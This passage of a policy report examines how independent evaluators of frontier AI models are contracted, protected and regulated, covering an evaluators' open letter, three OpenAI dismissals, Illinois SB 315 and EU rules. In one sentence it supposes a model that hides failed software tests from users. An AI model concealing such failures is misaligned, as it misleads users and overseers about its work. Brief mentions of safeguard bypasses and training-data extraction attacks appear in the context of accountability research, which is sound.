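- **Findings:** Evaluators keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of work. A developer may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators can also speak directly to the company's board.
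- **Access:** Evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. They can talk to staff one-on-one.
- **Retaliation:** Developers don't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their money.
- **Commercial ties:** Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and pay it nothing that depends on its findings.
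- **Range of views:** Each developer takes in several evaluators, who are free to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

More than 100 people had signed the letter by publication, and more than 200 had signed later, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*. The heads of Transluce, AVERI and Vals AI also signed, as did staff of METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit their organisations.

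The letter allows redaction, and the first ground it lists is the one developers care about most. It differs from the Frontier Model Forum mainly in its default. The Forum has the developer start with nothing disclosed and add the minimum, while the letter has the evaluator start with nearly everything and requires the developer to justify each cut.

Commercial evaluators could still charge ordinary fees. But the condition on other business would bar Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while the two sell products together. It might also bar Apollo from evaluating a developer that buys its monitoring software.

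Bak-Coleman sees the letter as an imitation of nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work inside power plants. Those inspectors work for a government regulator, whereas many of the letter's signatories come from organisations with ties to the AI industry. Page Hedley, for instance, signed as head of Guidelight AI Standards and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

The letter offers AEF-1, the evaluators' own checklist, as a model for contract terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a hypothetical example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator, funded by the charity of the company's main investor. During the evaluation,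 his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

The evaluators could close most of these gaps by adding questions to the checklist. But disclosure wouldn't resolve Bak-Coleman's objection that evaluators hope to be invited back. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove that hope.

### Testing without a contract

Researchers who test a product as ordinary customers sign no confidentiality agreement, so they can name any developer. But under the terms of use, the company may close their accounts or sue them if they try to make a model produce forbidden material. In 2024 a group of scholars therefore asked developers for "safe harbours", promises not to sue or shut out people who test their models in good faith.

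Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported protecting outsiders who report flaws in AI systems. The precedent was software security, where many companies already protect outsiders who do this and some pay them. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that extracted personal information from a model's training data and stole part of a commercial model. Such findings are valuable, but a company's lawyers could easily treat the research as an attack. In Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), Deb Raji, whose audits of face-analysis software named the companies, lists the lack of protection against retaliation among the main obstacles for auditors.

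The protection still did not exist when the Knight First Amendment Institute presented a later paper on reporting flaws in AI systems. According to that paper, many researchers keep the flaws they find to themselves, while others tell one developer but not the rest. The paper proposes a central system for passing reports on and recommends that governments buying AI prefer systems that outsiders have evaluated.

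Evaluators under contract may find it harder than other researchers to warn every developer affected by a flaw. Suppose a hypothetical firm, Northgate Testing, finds a way around one developer's safeguards and suspects that it also works on two rivals' models. A contract like OpenAI's supplier agreement would make the method confidential, so Northgate would need its client's consent to warn the rivals. A researcher with no contract could warn all three developers the same day, though none of them would have promised to respond well.

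### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator working inside a company depends on what the staff tell it, and the staff have confidentiality duties of their own. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety teams. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR, gives each researcher's account of the reason:

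| Researcher | Reason that OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She once needed the access for work, and couldn't get IT to remove it |

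"To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders wrote on October 9 that all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the same note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

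Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not revealed what the three disclosed or to whom. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. It may have had good reasons that it can't easily share. The three cases may also differ, since Wang's explanation has nothing to do with evaluators.

The dispute matters for evaluations even if OpenAI was right. An evaluator's contract sets what it may publish, but separate company rules, which the evaluator may never see, set what employees may tell it. Employees who are unsure what those rules allow will probably say less, and readers of the finished report would have no way to notice. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (writing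 as thezvi) calls those rules a key early test of the company's promises.

Before signing, an evaluator could ask for the staff rules and a written promise that nobody will face discipline for answering a question within the agreed scope.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI brought in that November. The terms OpenAI gave Apollo do set limits, but strict ones, since OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

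In a letter released by his office on September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access during their investigation. The letter doesn't compel an answer. OpenAI's published contract wording lets evaluators break confidentiality when a law or a court requires it, so a senator's request would not be enough for them to do so.

### The Illinois law

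The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, contains the most detailed American rules on AI audits. The House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit duty applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, if that is later. Each year, the company then has to go through these steps:

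1. It hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. It gives the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the job. It may require the auditor to read this on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and explains any material deviations. The report also covers the company's internal controls, the methods used, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
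4. The company makes its redactions. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and the redacted text. It sends the redacted text to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

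Suppose Northgate audits a developer whose published framework promises to test every model before release for whether it can help with biological weapons. Northgate finds that the developer skipped the test for one of four models, and delivers its report on March 1, 2029. The developer must publish this deviation under its own name by March 31. It can remove a description of the test for public safety, but it would struggle to justify hiding that it skipped the test.

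Suppose Northgate also notices that the model hides failed software tests from users. If the framework does not cover this behaviour, the finding may not belong in the report. The auditor checks whether a company follows the rules and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass every year.

The law requires less detail about tests of the models themselves. A large developer releasing a new model must summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It could do this without naming the evaluators or publishing their findings.

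The Illinois law's biggest weakness is that it doesn't assure the state of a complete copy of the audit report either. The attorney general can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's summary. Oddly, the Illinois law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, although its audit rules don't require anyone to send the state one. The exemption could be left over from an older draft, or it could be meant for reports the attorney general obtains during an investigation.

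The law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But if a company's summary plays down a problem and the state's copy lacks the relevant page, the attorney general may not know there is anything to investigate.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) draws a parallel with the audits that the European Union requires of very large online platforms. The European rules handle redaction better because a platform can remove confidential passages from the public version but must give regulators the complete report and its reasons for each removal.

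The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint sales business like Anthropic's with Accenture would count as one. A job offer from the company would presumably have to be listed among the auditor's conflicts of interest, though the law doesn't forbid such offers.

According to Levi and colleagues, a developer can't retaliate against employees who work on safety incidents if they disclose illegal activities. That would help someone who reports a skipped test, but it might not help someone who explains an ordinary log to an outside evaluator, as in Korbak's account of his job.

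Illinois treats safety incidents differently from audits. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and the public can't request the report. Starting in 2029, the state will produce a yearly "anonymized and aggregated" account of these incidents. In a year with only one or two incidents, officials may have to leave out almost everything to keep the developer anonymous. Naming the AI model, as the aviation reporting system names the aircraft model, would identify the developer.

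### California, New York and the European Union

Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent of the audit duty in the frontier AI laws of California or New York. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out this requirement. Two other California bills from 2025 addressed auditors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency.

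In Europe, developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to MINT Research, signatories with the most capable models must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code doesn't specify how much access is adequate. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have.

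| Rule | Who needs an outside assessment | Who receives the report | What the public gets | What the developer may remove | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer, then the state in redacted form | A summary and the redacted report | Trade secrets, and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | January 2028 |
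| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit report | The developer's own disclosures | Not applicable to audits | No audit duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, as part of the developer's own risk report | A summary, where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | August 2025 |

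Under the Code, a developer has to pass on outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. European regulators should therefore learn that an outside evaluation took place, but may not receive everything the evaluator wrote.

### Federal promises and proposals

The White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker. As quoted by NPR, its pledge on outside auditors would allow a report that only the company reads.

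The federal government's own reviews of frontier models were also confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind a June 2 executive order. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Without the framework, outsiders couldn't know what the government had found, or even what it had agreed to keep secret.

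Two proposals, Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators and the FRONTIER Act, would put outside checks into federal law. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the Act would turn independent verification into a profession like financial auditing, and that insurers could then cover AI disasters because they would have a trusted assessment. This is a good argument for audits but only a partial one for making them public, because an insurer can read a report under a confidentiality agreement and set its price.

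In Illinois, a developer can follow a federal rule in place of the state's only if state officials designate it and it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A purely voluntary accord wouldn't qualify. Wilson Sonsini (2026) contrasts this audit requirement with California and New York, where a federal substitute doesn't have to include audits.

### Financial audits and security reports

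Auditors in other fields have long published conclusions about evidence that the public can't see. They do it in two main ways.

When an accounting firm audits a listed American company, the names of both are public. The auditor publishes an opinion on whether the accounts are fair, usually in a standard form, so unusual wording is a warning. The working papers, which record the tests and evidence, stay private, but the auditor must keep them for seven years, and the regulator for audit firms can inspect them.

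Companies that store other businesses' data usually offer a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines the company's security controls and, if the company wishes, its controls over matters such as privacy. The more demanding version tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they can read the auditor's opinion, the individual tests and any failures, and the public may learn only that the report exists.

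| | Who reads the conclusion | Who reads the detailed tests | Who can check the auditor's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit of a listed company | Anyone | The auditor and its regulator | The regulator |
| SOC 2 report | Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | The same customers | Reviewers from other accounting firms |
| Illinois AI audit | Anyone, apart from redactions | Anyone, to the extent that the report covers them and the developer doesn't redact them | Nobody routinely |

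Readers of both traditional reports know which company the auditor examined. Neither profession has an established practice of publishing findings like "we audited a major bank and found serious problems". An anonymised AI result therefore departs from normal auditing, even though evaluators sometimes defend it by appealing to professional confidentiality.

Illinois has mostly copied the financial audit model, with a named company, a signed report and a public conclusion. Readers should get more detail than an ordinary financial audit opinion contains. But the state left out the inspection of working papers. It also lets developers stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies, so there may be little to inspect if someone later questions an audit.

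The approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also comes from auditing, where a company's managers make statements in their accounts and the auditor checks them. Under Apollo's principles, the developer makes safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove them, then reports on them publicly. Putting the claims in writing makes it harder for the developer to argue afterwards that the evaluator tested the wrong thing.

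The EU Code is closer to SOC 2 because the detailed report goes to a reader with a particular reason to see it, though that reader is a regulator rather than a customer. The double-blind test of Gemini is somewhat similar, since Google received a confidential report. But Google's customers have no right to read that report, whereas customers are the main audience for a SOC 2 report.

Evaluators could make more use of the SOC 2 model. If Northgate's contract forbids a public report, Northgate could ask for permission to show the full findings to business customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Those customers would learn the developer's name and the exact model version, which an anonymised report omits. Journalists, academics and people who use the model for free would still learn nothing, so this could supplement a public report but would be a poor replacement for one.

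Copying either model also means copying its main flaw, that the audited company picks and pays the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research finding that such incentives bias financial audits in management's favour. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron for consulting while auditing it. The client was named, the audit opinions were published and the working papers were kept private, and investors still learned of the fraud too late.
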